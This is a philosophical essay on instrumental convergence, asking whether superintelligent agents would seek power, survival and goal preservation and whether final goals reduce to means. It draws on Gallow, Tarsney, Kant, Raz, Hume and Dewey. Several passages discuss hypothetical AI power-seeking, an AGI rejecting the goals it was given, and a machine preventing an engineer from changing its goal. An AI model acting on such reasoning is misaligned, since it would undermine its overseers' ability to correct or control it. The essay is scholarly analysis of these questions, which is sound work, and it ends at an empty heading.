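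Having several goals can also restrain an agent that has been told to pursue only one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model available, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It refused, saying this would cause unnecessary harm. The answer shows that a language model can take account of things its instructions left out. But this was a single conversation about an imaginary situation, and a system that gives the right answer there might behave differently when it has tools and a difficult task.

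### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires might be random. His imaginary agent, Sia, gives every complete way the world could turn out a number for how much she likes it. Gallow assumes that we expect her to like all these worlds equally, that she is as likely to like a world some amount more than we expect as the same amount less, and that learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about the others. He then proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first of any two available acts as the second.

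This is consistent with what happened at the fork. The single plan "go right and take C" is no more likely to beat "go left" than to lose to it, but going right is the most likely first move because three of the four plans start that way. Gallow finds the same thing in a game where Sia is offered a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With four prizes, three of the four plans begin with waiting, so she is likely to wait on the first day, whether she commits to a plan at the start or decides each day by considering what she will choose later.

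Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, and another towards acts that leave less to chance. An act certain to lead to one world is exactly as good as that world, which might be wonderful or terrible. If an act is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds, its expected value is the average of their values, which tends to be less extreme. When Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of that average is half that of a single world's value. When there are at least three acts to choose from, one whose value can be more extreme is more likely to be the best, though also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable with a probability of about 38% and the least predictable with about 29%.

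Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires in many decisions, but he finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list: survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. If anything, he thinks, Sia might avoid making herself more intelligent, because she can't predict what she would do afterwards. The two biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that an early step which opens up more choices is favoured because more plans include it, but disfavoured because those plans are less predictable. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular case.

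One of his examples is a form of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with playing, so if her desires are random and all else is equal, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. In this game, a bias towards having more choices works against self-preservation.

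People often respond that a superintelligence like Sia would see few drawbacks to gathering resources or improving itself, so it would do so even for a small benefit. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about Sia's desires. If what she most wants is to calculate the digits of π, she may not want to stop calculating in order to take over the world, however easy it would be. One could respond that a short delay would let her calculate far more digits later with a planet's worth of computers. But that reply works only if she cares about the eventual number of digits and not about spending each moment calculating.

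### More power for any goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the traditional view. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about, where a lottery assigns probabilities to final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and more. Tarsney proves that an expected-utility maximiser with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

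The result is stronger if the extra power extends in every direction, as it might for someone who gets more money or computing power. In the stronger position, an agent can improve on the best lottery available in the weaker one by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. An agent that prefers at least one outcome to another will therefore choose the stronger position, and will even accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach it.

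This recovers some of the means that Gallow couldn't find. A dead agent can do nothing, so only one lottery is open to it. If it survived, it could presumably produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and it could also do other things. Free information likewise removes no options, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Tarsney acknowledges that both examples are somewhat idealised and that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

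Tarsney's disagreement with Gallow is largely about what can count as an outcome. If Sia can care about how a result comes about as well as about the result, then "I died" and "I lived and did nothing" are different outcomes, even if the rest of the world is the same. Sia then can't reach every outcome by surviving that it could reach by dying. Tarsney's approach suits agents that care mainly about results, while Gallow's suits agents that might care about anything. We would need to know more about real agents' goals to decide which approach describes them better.

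Tarsney also proves that, when there are three or more possible outcomes, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. For example, two raffles might offer the same four prizes. In the first, the player rules out one prize and gets one of the other three at random. In the second, she names one prize, which she gets half the time, and each of the others comes up one time in six. A player who would be equally happy with any prize except one, which is worthless to her, should choose the first raffle. There she can rule out the worthless prize and is certain to be happy, while in the second she would be happy only five times out of six. A player who wants only one prize should choose the second raffle, which gives her a 1/2 chance of getting it instead of 1/3. Which raffle gives a player more power therefore depends on how many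 of the prizes she would be happy with.

Such differences hardly matter once an agent has absolute power. It could bring about any outcome with certainty, so whatever its goal, it would not prefer to be in any other position. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power than to behaviour in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and pursuing power closes off other things, such as a quiet private life. More power for one agent also need not mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza.

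All these writers assume we know what it is for a means to help with a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this relation, which philosophers call promotion. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal by making the agent more likely to achieve it. Whether it does so depends on the alternative used for comparison. Buying a lottery ticket makes someone more likely to become rich than doing nothing would, but perhaps not more likely than investing the money would. Other accounts appeal to how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin concludes that neither kind of account supports the dangerous form of convergence. The formal models partly avoid this difficulty because they fix the goal and the alternatives in advance, so the available actions can be compared directly to find the best one.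 The informal argument never specifies the goal or the alternatives.

### Taking the final goals away

These results all concern agents with final goals. Turner and colleagues vary the reward function, Gallow varies Sia's desires, and Tarsney varies the utility function, each asking what agents with different goals would do in the same situation. The results are poor evidence that final goals reduce to means, because they wouldn't apply to an agent without final goals.

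Give every state in the world with two rooms the same reward, c. Every policy then earns exactly the same total, so every policy is optimal. The formula for POWER gives c for each room and also for the off state, so more options no longer mean more POWER. The agent has no reason to go right or to stay switched on. Tarsney excludes agents of this kind from his results because an agent that values every outcome equally has "in effect, no final goals". His proof about power in every direction shows why he has to. It relies on moving probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more, and for an indifferent agent there are no such outcomes. (Models that do without a reward function altogether need a separate discussion.)

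A follower of Land could accept this and say that all these different agents turn out to want power. An orthogonalist can again reply that agents which share a means use it for different things. Thorstad's agent, for instance, would use absolute power to switch herself off, which would end her power. If power were her real purpose, she would have a good reason not to do this. An agent could have power or intelligence as its final goal, but in these models that is one utility function among many, and none of the theorems implies that it is more common than the others.

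These results fit Fourie's Aristotelian view that a means is necessary only if some end is to come about. He thinks of AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use. If developers reward a system for planning far ahead and then deploy it where resources are limited, it may need to acquire resources to achieve its end, even though nobody asked it to. A system's ends can also conflict, because the training objective, the company's purposes and the user's intentions may all differ.

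Aristotle also allows for accidents. He describes a man who goes to market for some other reason and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. Similarly, a combination of training data, instructions and circumstances might lead a system to do something that looks like seeking power, although its goal doesn't require it. A single case of such behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the system has power as an instrumental goal.

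"Necessary" is too strong a word for most of the means on Omohundro's list. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. She doesn't need advanced technology or a larger mind, and getting them would delay the milk. Fourie's account can accommodate this, because what is necessary depends on the end, the surroundings and how much time the agent has. The example also fits his practical proposal that developers might shorten the period over which systems plan. In Turner and colleagues' model, that corresponds to lowering γ, and we saw that an agent that looks only one step ahead has no use for extra options.

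Fourie writes about ends that people impose on machines, but the argument doesn't depend on the ends being imposed. Aristotle applied the same idea to living things, whose ends he thought were natural, so it covers animals and people too. In either case, the need for the means comes from the end and disappears with it. None of this settles whether an agent that wants an end thereby wants the means as well. That is version (a) of the reduction thesis, and it depends on what it is to will something, which we can't learn by counting reward functions.

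## Whether willing an end includes willing its means

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known statement of the idea behind version (a), that wanting an end is already wanting its means. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the means that are indispensable to it and in her power, so far as reason governs what she does. Kant thought this followed from what it is to will something, which is more than wishing for it. A woman can wish she spoke Portuguese without doing anything about it. Once she has set herself to learn it, she has committed herself to practising, because there is no other way to learn.

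Both qualifications matter. People often set themselves an end and then fail to do what it requires, so the principle describes how someone wills when she is reasoning well, rather than a law of psychology. Since the learner could succeed with a teacher, a set of recordings or a year in Lisbon, her decision doesn't commit her to any one of these.

### Kant's principle and Land's conclusion

Land doesn't seem to have stated this principle anywhere. The nearest he comes is the inference at the end of "Will-to-Think", from the claim that whatever we consistently want leads through Pythia, his superintelligence, to the claim that Pythia is what we really want. The Kantian wording is therefore a reconstruction. It is a natural one, because Land's "consistently" does much the same job as Kant's condition about reason. The argument would go like this:

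1. A rational agent that wills an end also wills whatever is indispensable to it.
2. Superintelligence is indispensable to every end.
3. So a rational agent that wills any end at all wills superintelligence.
4. So superintelligence is all that any rational agent really wills.

Lê comes closer to saying this outright in *What AI Wants*, arguing that because anything we could want requires power, "what we really want is power itself". He quotes a note in which Nietzsche wrote that to will at all is to intend to become stronger, and also to intend the means of becoming stronger. But in the note, growth is an end with its own means, so means and ends remain distinct. Lê also distinguishes a lower type of agent, exemplified by humans, that treats power as a means to survival from a higher type that pursues power for its own sake. If the lower type exists, some agents want power only as a means.

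The second step is doubtful. Pollack quotes Land as saying that "(almost) any terminal goals" require the Omohundro drives, and the "almost" leaves room for agents to whom the argument doesn't apply. A means can also be very useful without being indispensable. Finlay points out in *Against All Reason?* that if a, b and c are the only ways to reach an end, then the only necessary means is "a or b or c". In an example from Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), someone who wants to be in Oxford could drive, catch a train or a bus, or beg a lift from a friend. She has to do one of these, but no particular one. Every end requires some means, but it doesn't follow that there is one means that every end requires.

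The journey to Oxford also counts against version (a) as it stands, which says that no one wants the end separately from the means. Suppose the traveller plans to take the train, hears that the drivers are on strike and catches the bus. If she had willed the train and Oxford together in a single, indivisible act, the strike would have ended that act, and it would be unclear why she went to the bus stop instead of home. The obvious explanation is that she still wanted to be in Oxford.

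Suppose, though, that the second step were true. The third would then follow from the first two, but the fourth would still not follow from the third. Write W(x, e) for "x wills e" and M for the shared means. The third step is

for every x and every e: if W(x, e), then W(x, M)

and the fourth is

for every x and every e: if W(x, e), then e = M.

Under the first formula, M is one of the things that every agent with an end wills, while under the second it is the only thing. The second would also make the first trivial, because if agents willed only M, the first would mean only that whoever wills M wills M. The discovery that agents with different ends all need energy or intelligence is interesting only if such agents exist.

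### Two machines beside a lake

A counterexample has to make the third step true and the fourth false. Imagine two machines on opposite shores of a lake. One has the goal of keeping the lake frozen all year for skaters, and the other has the goal of keeping it warm all year for swimmers. Neither can do anything without electricity, so for the first few months both build generators and charge batteries, and an observer can't tell which machine has which goal. Once the batteries are full, one machine starts to chill the water and the other starts to heat it.

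Energy is the only thing that both machines will, but each also wills something the other doesn't. If either willed only energy, it would not run down its battery on the lake.

The substitution test distinguishes machines that looked the same while they were charging their batteries. Suppose the climate changes and the lake freezes permanently, and the machines know this. The first has what it wanted and can switch off its generators, while the second needs more energy than before. A third machine that wanted energy for its own sake would not change its behavior.

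A follower of Land might object that no real machine gets such a guarantee, so the first one would keep gathering energy in case of a thaw. It probably would, and this would make it harder to distinguish from the third. But the size of its reserve would depend on how likely a thaw was and how much energy it would take to refreeze the lake. The third machine would consider the weather only when it affected the generators.

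Lê goes further in his doctoral thesis. According to the summary on the ADM+S Centre's *Dr Vincent Le* page, he suggests that an artificial general intelligence might reject the goals people give it and pursue power as an ultimate end. This doesn't follow even if every goal requires power. The machine on the cold shore wants energy because it wants ice, which gives it no reason to give up the ice for more energy. Some machine might do so anyway, but something else would have to explain it, such as how people had trained it.

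### Giving up the end

On the simplest reading of Kant's principle, someone who has an end ought to take the means it requires. Finlay gives a counterexample in which a man plans to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, then finds that he can get one only by stealing it. On this reading he ought to steal the ring, but the reasonable thing to do is give up the plan.

Many philosophers therefore understand the principle as a choice between taking the necessary means and giving up the end, a view that Finlay credits to Korsgaard, Thomas Hill and John Broome. Broome treats the principle as a requirement of coherence. The husband would be incoherent if he still intended to give her the ring, believed he could get it only by stealing, and did not intend to steal. He can become coherent by deciding to steal the ring or by choosing another present, and coherence alone doesn't settle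 which he should do.

An agent that meets the requirement by dropping its end loses that reason to want the means, but Land needs a commitment to the means that would survive the loss of any particular end.

Kant's principle is also about willing, and people want many things they don't will. Finlay imagines someone who values world peace but believes the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. He doesn't intend the slaughter, and it would be unreasonable to demand that he stop valuing peace, so he can want an end and reject its only means without being irrational. The same could happen with Pythia. A patient might long for a cure, believe only a superintelligence could find one, and still hope nobody builds it. Land's inference is about wanting, so he can't simply borrow Kant's principle to support it.

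If an agent can meet the requirement by dropping its end, this also affects whether it must keep its final goals unchanged, which is one of the means on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence (2025)* argues that a rational agent has no general tendency to preserve its goals. Abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. Finlay makes a similar point about everyday plans. If someone wants something on Monday that would require her to act on Thursday, but no longer wants it by Thursday, it would be unreasonable to insist that she act.

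This seems right about the moment when the agent drops the goal, but less convincing about the time before. Suppose the machine on the cold shore learns on Monday that an engineer will make it indifferent to ice on Thursday. On Monday it still wants the lake frozen next year, and stopping the engineer may be the only way to ensure that. If so, by doing nothing it would fail to take a necessary means to an end it has. Its reason for guarding the goal would still come from wanting the ice, so the means would still depend on the end.

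### Where the reason for the means comes from

Raz denies that people create reasons just by adopting ends. A would-be murderer does not give himself a reason to poison his victim by making it his goal to kill him. In Raz's view, the value of doing something gives people a reason to do it, and so also reasons to take the steps that would make it possible, which he calls facilitative reasons.

People can have such reasons even for things they don't care about. Raz describes Annabel, who cares only about her career and feeds her two-year-old child only to stop his crying or to avoid prosecution. She has a reason to feed him properly, and therefore to buy food, even though feeding him properly isn't one of her ends. Raz recognises that this doesn't explain why a murderer who is determined to kill but forgets to buy the poison seems irrational in the same way as a good person who bungles a good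 plan. He thinks our ends affect what it is rational for us to do, but not by giving us reasons.

A facilitative reason to take a step toward an end disappears when the step would no longer help. Someone with a reason to visit her grandmother on Easter Island today has a reason to buy a plane ticket. If an air strike grounds the flights, she loses her reason to buy the ticket but keeps her reason to visit.

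Having the means to an end can sometimes strengthen the reason to pursue it. Raz notes that someone who is choosing between two equally good films, and buys a ticket for one, now has a better reason to see that one. A follower of Land could cite this example in support, since an agent with vast computing power has more reason than others to take up projects that use it. But the person choosing a film already had reason to see either one, and a ticket would not give her a reason to see a film with nothing to recommend it.

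Many philosophers who follow Hume hold that all reasons come from desires, but accept that people ought to take the means to whatever they desire. Korsgaard and others object that this rule can't itself come from a desire, because it applies to people whatever they desire, and that anyone who accepts it therefore has no principled ground for ruling out other demands of reason. Korsgaard also argues that the rule makes no sense unless there are also norms for ends. Suppose a person's end were simply whatever she went on to pursue. If she meant to catch the early train but stayed in bed, her end would have changed to staying in bed, and she could never fail to take the means to her ends. To say that she failed, we have to hold that she was still committed to catching the train. Korsgaard thinks she can have that commitment only if she regards the end as one she ought to pursue.

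Finlay, who defends the desire-based view, accepts much of this, including that Humeans aren't entitled to the rule, but he gives up the rule rather than the view. He argues that a genuine command of reason must be possible to disobey, and that anyone who thinks about it must be able to see that it is reasonable. He claims that no version of the rule meets both conditions. Roughly, if willing an end includes pursuing it, nobody could will the end and ignore the means, so nobody could disobey the rule. If willing an end is only wanting it, the rule makes unreasonable demands, as it did of the man who valued world peace. Finlay therefore thinks desires, together with beliefs about what will satisfy them, are enough to explain why people take the means to their ends.

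The woman who stayed in bed is a difficult case for him. She seems to have decided to catch the train and never to have changed her mind, yet she didn't get up. A Humean can say that her desire to sleep was stronger at the time. That may be true, but it doesn't account for her later sense that she had been irrational and not just sleepy. Neither view supports the reduction thesis, because Korsgaard's rule applies only to people who have ends, and Finlay's explanation begins with a desire for an end.

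### What counts as a means

Most of the debate assumes that whether a step is a means to an end depends only on cause and effect, not on what the agent thinks is good about the end. In *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, O'Connell (2024) argues instead that what counts as a means depends partly on the agent's conception of the end, including her understanding of it as good in itself.

Suppose a woman wants to be reconciled with her sister. She could get them back at the same table by paying her sister to come to dinner every Sunday. But if she values reconciliation because it involves forgiveness, the payment isn't a means to it. A Humean can reply that she has described her end too loosely, and that once she specifies forgiveness instead of dinner, her means are whatever would bring it about. This is a good reply to O'Connell, but it doesn't help Land. On either view, nobody could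 list her means without first knowing her end, and those means might not include more computing power.

Some reasoning that looks like it is about means is about what an end consists of. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan describes someone who intends to respect another person's privacy and so knocks before entering her room. In this situation, knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to, not a way to produce some further state called respect. Sylvan also describes a diner who wants something light and vegetarian, sees that a salad is the only such dish on the menu, and decides that it would be very nice. These cases are the best support for version (a), since it is hard to separate the general intention from the specific one. But the diner now wants the salad for its own sake, so her reasoning has added a final goal instead of removing one.

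Sylvan also distinguishes means from preconditions. Breakfast may be necessary for writing a paper in the afternoon, but eating it is not part of writing the paper, much as a fire needs oxygen but oxygen doesn't start it. Pollack overlooks this distinction when he explains Land's list of shared means. He writes that if he wants to read *Hamlet*, he has to learn to read, and he concludes that such requirements must become "goals in themselves". Most adults who pick up *Hamlet* can already read, so for them literacy is a precondition and not a goal of any kind.

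Survival is usually like this too. A woman reading *Hamlet* has to stay alive to finish it, but she doesn't normally set out to do so. Raz counts both preconditions and means as facilitating steps. This is sensible for planning, because if her house caught fire she would have to act to stay alive. Until then, it would be odd to say that she was willing her survival, let alone that survival was what she really wanted from reading the play.

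Foreseen side effects differ from means because the agent doesn't need them. The machine that heats the lake predicts that fog will form over the water. If its heater broke, it would look for another way to warm the lake, but if no fog formed, it would do nothing. The fog is therefore not a means, even if it is certain to form. Nearly everything a machine does gives off waste heat, so almost any goal it could have "leads through" waste heat in some sense. If that were enough to make something an agent's real goal, waste heat would be the real goal of almost any machine.

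Pythia may be a side effect of this kind. Suppose people who buy phones and games pay for the development of better chips, better chips lead to a superintelligence, and the buyers know this. They still buy the phones to talk to their friends. The superintelligence would be a foreseen result of their getting what they want. Kant's principle covers only means, so it would not imply that they will the superintelligence. Land's account of capitalism in "Monkey Business" fits this description rather well, since it says that industry grows because shoppers are pursuing something else.

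### Uncertain ends and flexible means

These objections don't rule out a more modest claim, that an agent unsure of its ends has reason to favour means that would serve many of the ends it might have. One of Raz's film examples provides a starting point. Someone can see only one of three films today, A, B or C. A and B are equally worth seeing, and both are better choices than C. She hasn't decided, so she has no end yet, but Raz thinks she already has a reason to take steps towards seeing A and another to take steps towards seeing B.

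Raz doesn't consider a ticket valid for either film, but a filmgoer might pay extra for one. Suppose she will discover this evening which film she is in the mood for. Seeing that film is worth $20 to her, and seeing the other is worth nothing. A ticket for one film costs $10, and a ticket valid for either costs $11. If she thinks both moods are equally likely, an ordinary ticket gives her an expected gain of ½ × 20 − 10 = $0, while the flexible one gives her 20 − 11 = $9. If she thinks she will prefer film A with probability p, a ticket for A gives her an expected gain of 20p − 10, which is more than $9 only if p is above 0.95. She should therefore buy the flexible ticket unless she is nearly certain which film she will want to see.

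Land's argument is most persuasive for money, knowledge and intelligence, which resemble the flexible ticket. Someone who suspects that her present goals are mistaken has a good reason to learn more and to keep her resources in a form she can use later, and the reason grows stronger as her doubts become more serious. She can have this reason without knowing what she will eventually want, as long as she expects that something will be worth wanting. If she were sure that neither film would be any good, she would have no reason to buy either kind of ticket. She also has to choose at some point. If her ticket never expired and she decided every evening to keep her options open, she would have spent $11 without ever seeing a film.

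## Whether every goal could be a means to a further goal

Version (b) of the reduction thesis says that whatever a person wants, she wants it for the sake of something else. The filmgoer who keeps her options open every evening fits this description, because she always acts so that she can choose again the next day. We can examine the claim by repeatedly asking a person "What for?" If her answers stop at something she wants for itself, (b) is false. Otherwise, they either go on forever or return to something she has already mentioned.

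Suppose she has ten goals, and each is only a means to another of the ten. By her tenth answer at the latest, she must name a goal that has already come up. So (b) can be true of someone with a finite number of goals only if some of those goals form a circle, because a chain that never repeats requires infinitely many goals.

### Aristotle's last end

Aristotle gave the classic objection to an endless series of means near the beginning of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he wrote, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". He added that if we want everything else for the sake of one end, that end must be the chief good, and knowing it would help us live well.

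Even if every goal serves some final goal, it doesn't follow that they all serve the same one, just as every train has a last stop but no station is the last stop for all trains. The passage can look as if it makes this mistake, but Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, defends Aristotle against the charge. He reads the passage as showing only that if people want some things only as means, they must want something for its own sake. Land needs the stronger claim that all goals serve the same final goal, and he would still have to show that this goal is intelligence.

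Hardie accuses Aristotle of confusing two ideas of a single end. An inclusive end is a plan for achieving one's most important goals together, as fully as possible. A dominant end is one object that everything else serves, which for Aristotle was philosophy. Hardie thinks the best life can't consist of getting one thing and losing all the rest.

Land's intelligence is a dominant end. Most people who say they do everything for the sake of a good life have an inclusive end in mind, which gives no support to (b). A woman who plans her week so that she can see her children and play the cello is not doing those things as a means to a well-planned week.

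### Whether the line could go on forever

Thomas Hobbes thought that people normally pursue something like an endless series of goals. In a passage from *Leviathan* that Hardie quotes, he denied that there is any "utmost aim" and described happiness as a continual progress of desire from one object to another, in which reaching the first is only the way to the second. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Trouble with Instrumentalism* (2018) finds no contradiction in a chain of justification without a last link. If each link is justified by the next, it is unclear why the whole chain should need its own justification.

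There is indeed no contradiction, and even a finite mind could have infinitely many goals if it followed a rule. Imagine a collector who wants one coin only in order to get two, two only in order to get three, and so on. She would happily skip from two coins to a thousand, since she wants each number only for the sake of what comes after it. Now suppose someone proposes to stop her collecting for good. If she would mind, then she wants her collection to keep growing, and growth is her final goal. If she wouldn't mind, it is hard to see why she picked up the first coin. Each step gives her a reason for the one before, but only if she already has a reason to take the later step. A cheque can be good because another cheque covers it, but if there is never any money in any of the accounts, nobody gets paid. (A value function has the same problem when no state carries a reward.)

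Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, gives "empty and vain" a more psychological meaning. He says that people can't make sense of what they are doing if each of their goals matters only because it helps them reach another, and that they will tend to lose interest.

Moran (2007), reviewing Frankfurt's later book in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, doubts that anyone could live a life in which everything is done only as a means. He describes a man who goes to work only to pay the rent, and pays the rent only to have somewhere to live. Moran doubts that we can explain why the man wants somewhere to live while keeping everything he does a mere means. If we can't, the description doesn't fit any possible life, so there is no such life to call empty. Moran also points out that activities which are never finished, such as being a parent or a musician, needn't seem empty.

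Moran's doubt is more damaging to (b) than Frankfurt's warning. People without final goals could exist even if Frankfurt is right that they would be bored and dissatisfied, but if Moran is right, there may be no such people. He hasn't proved this, and the coin collector example suggests we can at least write down a set of goals in which each is a means to the next, but it is much harder to explain why someone with only those goals would do anything.

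### Hume's questions

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, Hume says, he can't give any reason. The man might also say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure. Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask for a further reason here too. He concludes that there can't be a "progress in infinitum" and that something must be desirable on its own account.

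Hume asserts this conclusion more than he proves it, and the man's silence is weak evidence, because people often fail to notice or admit what they want something for. Another man might say that he hates pain because it keeps him from working, that he works for money, and that he wants money to pay a doctor to relieve his pain. His answers to Hume's questions would then go in a circle. But if he would still want an anaesthetic for a tooth extraction on his day off, he doesn't hate pain only because it interferes with his work.

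Pain makes animals protect their injuries, which may well explain why they came to hate it. This supports version (c), that every final goal began as a means. But the man in the dentist's chair is not trying to protect an injury when he asks for a drug that will stop him from noticing one.

The philosopher Stephen Maitzen, whom Philosophical Disquisitions quotes, thinks we can step back from any purpose we understand and question it. We can ask "What's so great about that?" even about glorifying God forever. This is a good argument against searching for a purpose that nobody could question, but it doesn't support (b). If we ask Hume's man what is so bad about pain, he may have no satisfying answer, but it doesn't follow that he avoids pain for the sake of something else.

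Health and money are good examples of convergent means because they help with so many goals. They come in the middle of the man's answers, and further questions lead to pain and pleasure. Hume also thought that some chains end in something other than the man's own comfort. In the next paragraph he calls virtue an end that people desire "without fee and reward", for the immediate satisfaction it gives.

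### Dewey's provisional ends

The American philosopher John Dewey objected to the idea of a fixed final goal. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people judge ends and means together and revise each in light of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She could cross it on a log, but the log is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her badly. There is also a hungry-looking bear on the other side, and getting to the lake now seems less attractive. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as settled before finding out what reaching it would involve and what would follow.

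Dewey's earlier book *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) goes further. It suggests that people first threw things and shot without any purpose, then noticed results they liked, and later set up targets to make shooting more interesting. So the target exists for the sake of the shooting. Dewey called a foreseen result that guides someone's present choice an end-in-view, and wrote that in a strict sense it is "a means in present action". For a sailor, the harbour is the place where he will have to start doing something else. Dewey called ends "literally endless" because each one people reach leads to new activities with new ends.

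This sounds like version (b), but it combines two observations that don't imply (b). First, thinking about an end helps people direct what they are doing. An archer's thought of hitting the target is a means to aiming well, but she wants to hit the target, or perhaps to spend a pleasant afternoon shooting, and she may want either for its own sake. Second, something always comes after an end. A sailor who comes home to see his family will have to unload the cargo when he arrives, but he didn't come home to unload it.

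Dewey explained "endless ends" as meaning that there are "no fixed self-enclosed finalities". So he is arguing against fixed goals, and a goal can be final without being fixed. The woman at the ditch may have wanted to swim in the lake purely because she loves swimming, but given up the idea as soon as she saw the bear. Her safety mattered more to her, but that didn't make the swim a means. A goal can also be fixed without being final. A soldier might refuse to leave his post whatever happened, but only because he wants to protect the town behind it.

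The usual objection to Dewey is that the woman turned back only because she already cared about not being hurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted this, agreeing that judgement at some point runs up against the "brute act of holding something dear". She can later question what she holds dear, but only while holding something else dear. On Dewey's account, then, people always have some goals that they aren't treating as means, although those goals may change.

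Dewey's view is a bigger problem for anyone who assumes that final goals are given before deliberation starts. The encyclopedia describes a man who usually cares more about a suit's price and durability than its style, but who now needs a suit to interview for a much better-paid job. He may decide that style matters more this time, and he may end up caring more about style than he did before. The theorems about convergent means leave out such changes because they hold each agent's goals fixed while it chooses.

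### Eating to live and living to eat

A chain of reasons can also form a circle. Imagine an animal that eats only to live and lives only to eat. If eating and living are worth exactly the same to it, both could be worth a great deal or nothing at all, and the circle doesn't determine which. If we offered the animal a painless death, which would end both its life and its meals, nothing in the circle would give it a reason to refuse.

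Real cases look less mysterious because at least one of the two things is also an end. Hardie gives the example of riders, who use bridles, and bridle-makers, who may ride to work. Each activity serves the other, but many people also ride for enjoyment, which is enough to give both activities a point.

The circle also depends on talking about eating and living in general. Particular meals form a sequence, in which today's lunch keeps the animal alive to eat tomorrow's, until some lunch is the last. A prisoner who chooses his favourite dish on the night before his execution knows it will not keep him alive for long. If he still wants it, he wants it for itself, or for the pleasure or comfort it gives him.

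The animal might instead want the whole pattern of eating and living to continue, in which case its meals would be parts of something it wants for its own sake. Land's picture of an intelligence that uses itself to become more intelligent is circular in the same way. Either the intelligence wants the process for its own sake, as Land accepts when he calls intelligence "a value for itself", or the circle gives it no reason to continue.

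### Why it helps to want things for themselves

Final goals may also depend on means in a less obvious way. *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt, 2009) sets out the familiar view that a means derives its value from an end outside itself. In his lecture on love, Frankfurt argues that this view overlooks the difference between reaching an end and having one. A gardener benefits from her garden when it is in flower, but she also benefits all year from having it to work on. Frankfurt says that without final ends, people would have nothing worthwhile to do.

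They would then be bored, which he thinks is more serious than it sounds. A bored person's attention fades until she tends to fall asleep, and if this went far enough, no active self would be left. He therefore treats the wish to avoid boredom as a form of self-preservation that protects the liveliness of the self rather than the life of the body. Since people need useful work for its own sake, he concludes that means have value as ends because they are useful, and that final ends are useful because people value them as ends.

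A follower of Land could argue that if final goals protect the self from boredom, they seem to be means to self-preservation, which is one of the Omohundro drives. Frankfurt considers a similar worry about a man who tells a woman that his love for her is what makes his life worth living. She is unlikely to conclude that he is using her. He gets the benefit only if he cares about her for her own sake, so he can't get it by pretending, or by caring about her only while he benefits. Frankfurt also holds that no one else can substitute for the person one loves, so if the man would have been just as content with any other woman who kept him from being bored, he didn't love her in Frankfurt's sense.

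The usefulness of final goals is a reason to have them, and may help explain why people do. If all goals were only instrumental, there would be no final goals to provide this benefit.

Moran instead questions Frankfurt's hope that final ends will unify a person's life and cure her of ambivalence. People pursue all sorts of things for their own sake, including games of tennis, and someone who plays tennis for its own sake may still play half-heartedly or lose interest after a few years. Moran suspects that Frankfurt is thinking of the few large aims around which some people organise their lives, and he sees no argument that everyone needs such aims. For the dispute over (b), a single game that someone plays for its own sake is a sufficient counterexample.

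The philosopher David Schmidtz describes a goal that people can achieve only by acquiring other goals. In his example, a teenager named Kate doesn't know what to do with her life but wants something to pursue. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time she pursues surgery as an end in itself. Schmidtz calls her original goal a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by bringing other ends into being.

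Kate had an instrumental reason to choose surgery, since it gave her the career she was looking for, but that may not be why she still operates on people. Suppose that twenty years later someone offers her another occupation that would absorb her just as much. If she would be equally happy to take it, surgery is still only her means of having something to pursue. If she would refuse because she wants to go on being a surgeon, surgery has become a final goal, as John Stuart Mill thought money and virtue could. Her case therefore fits version (c) better than (b). If (b) were true, her teenage wish could never have come true, because she wanted something to pursue for itself.

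### Making a vague end definite

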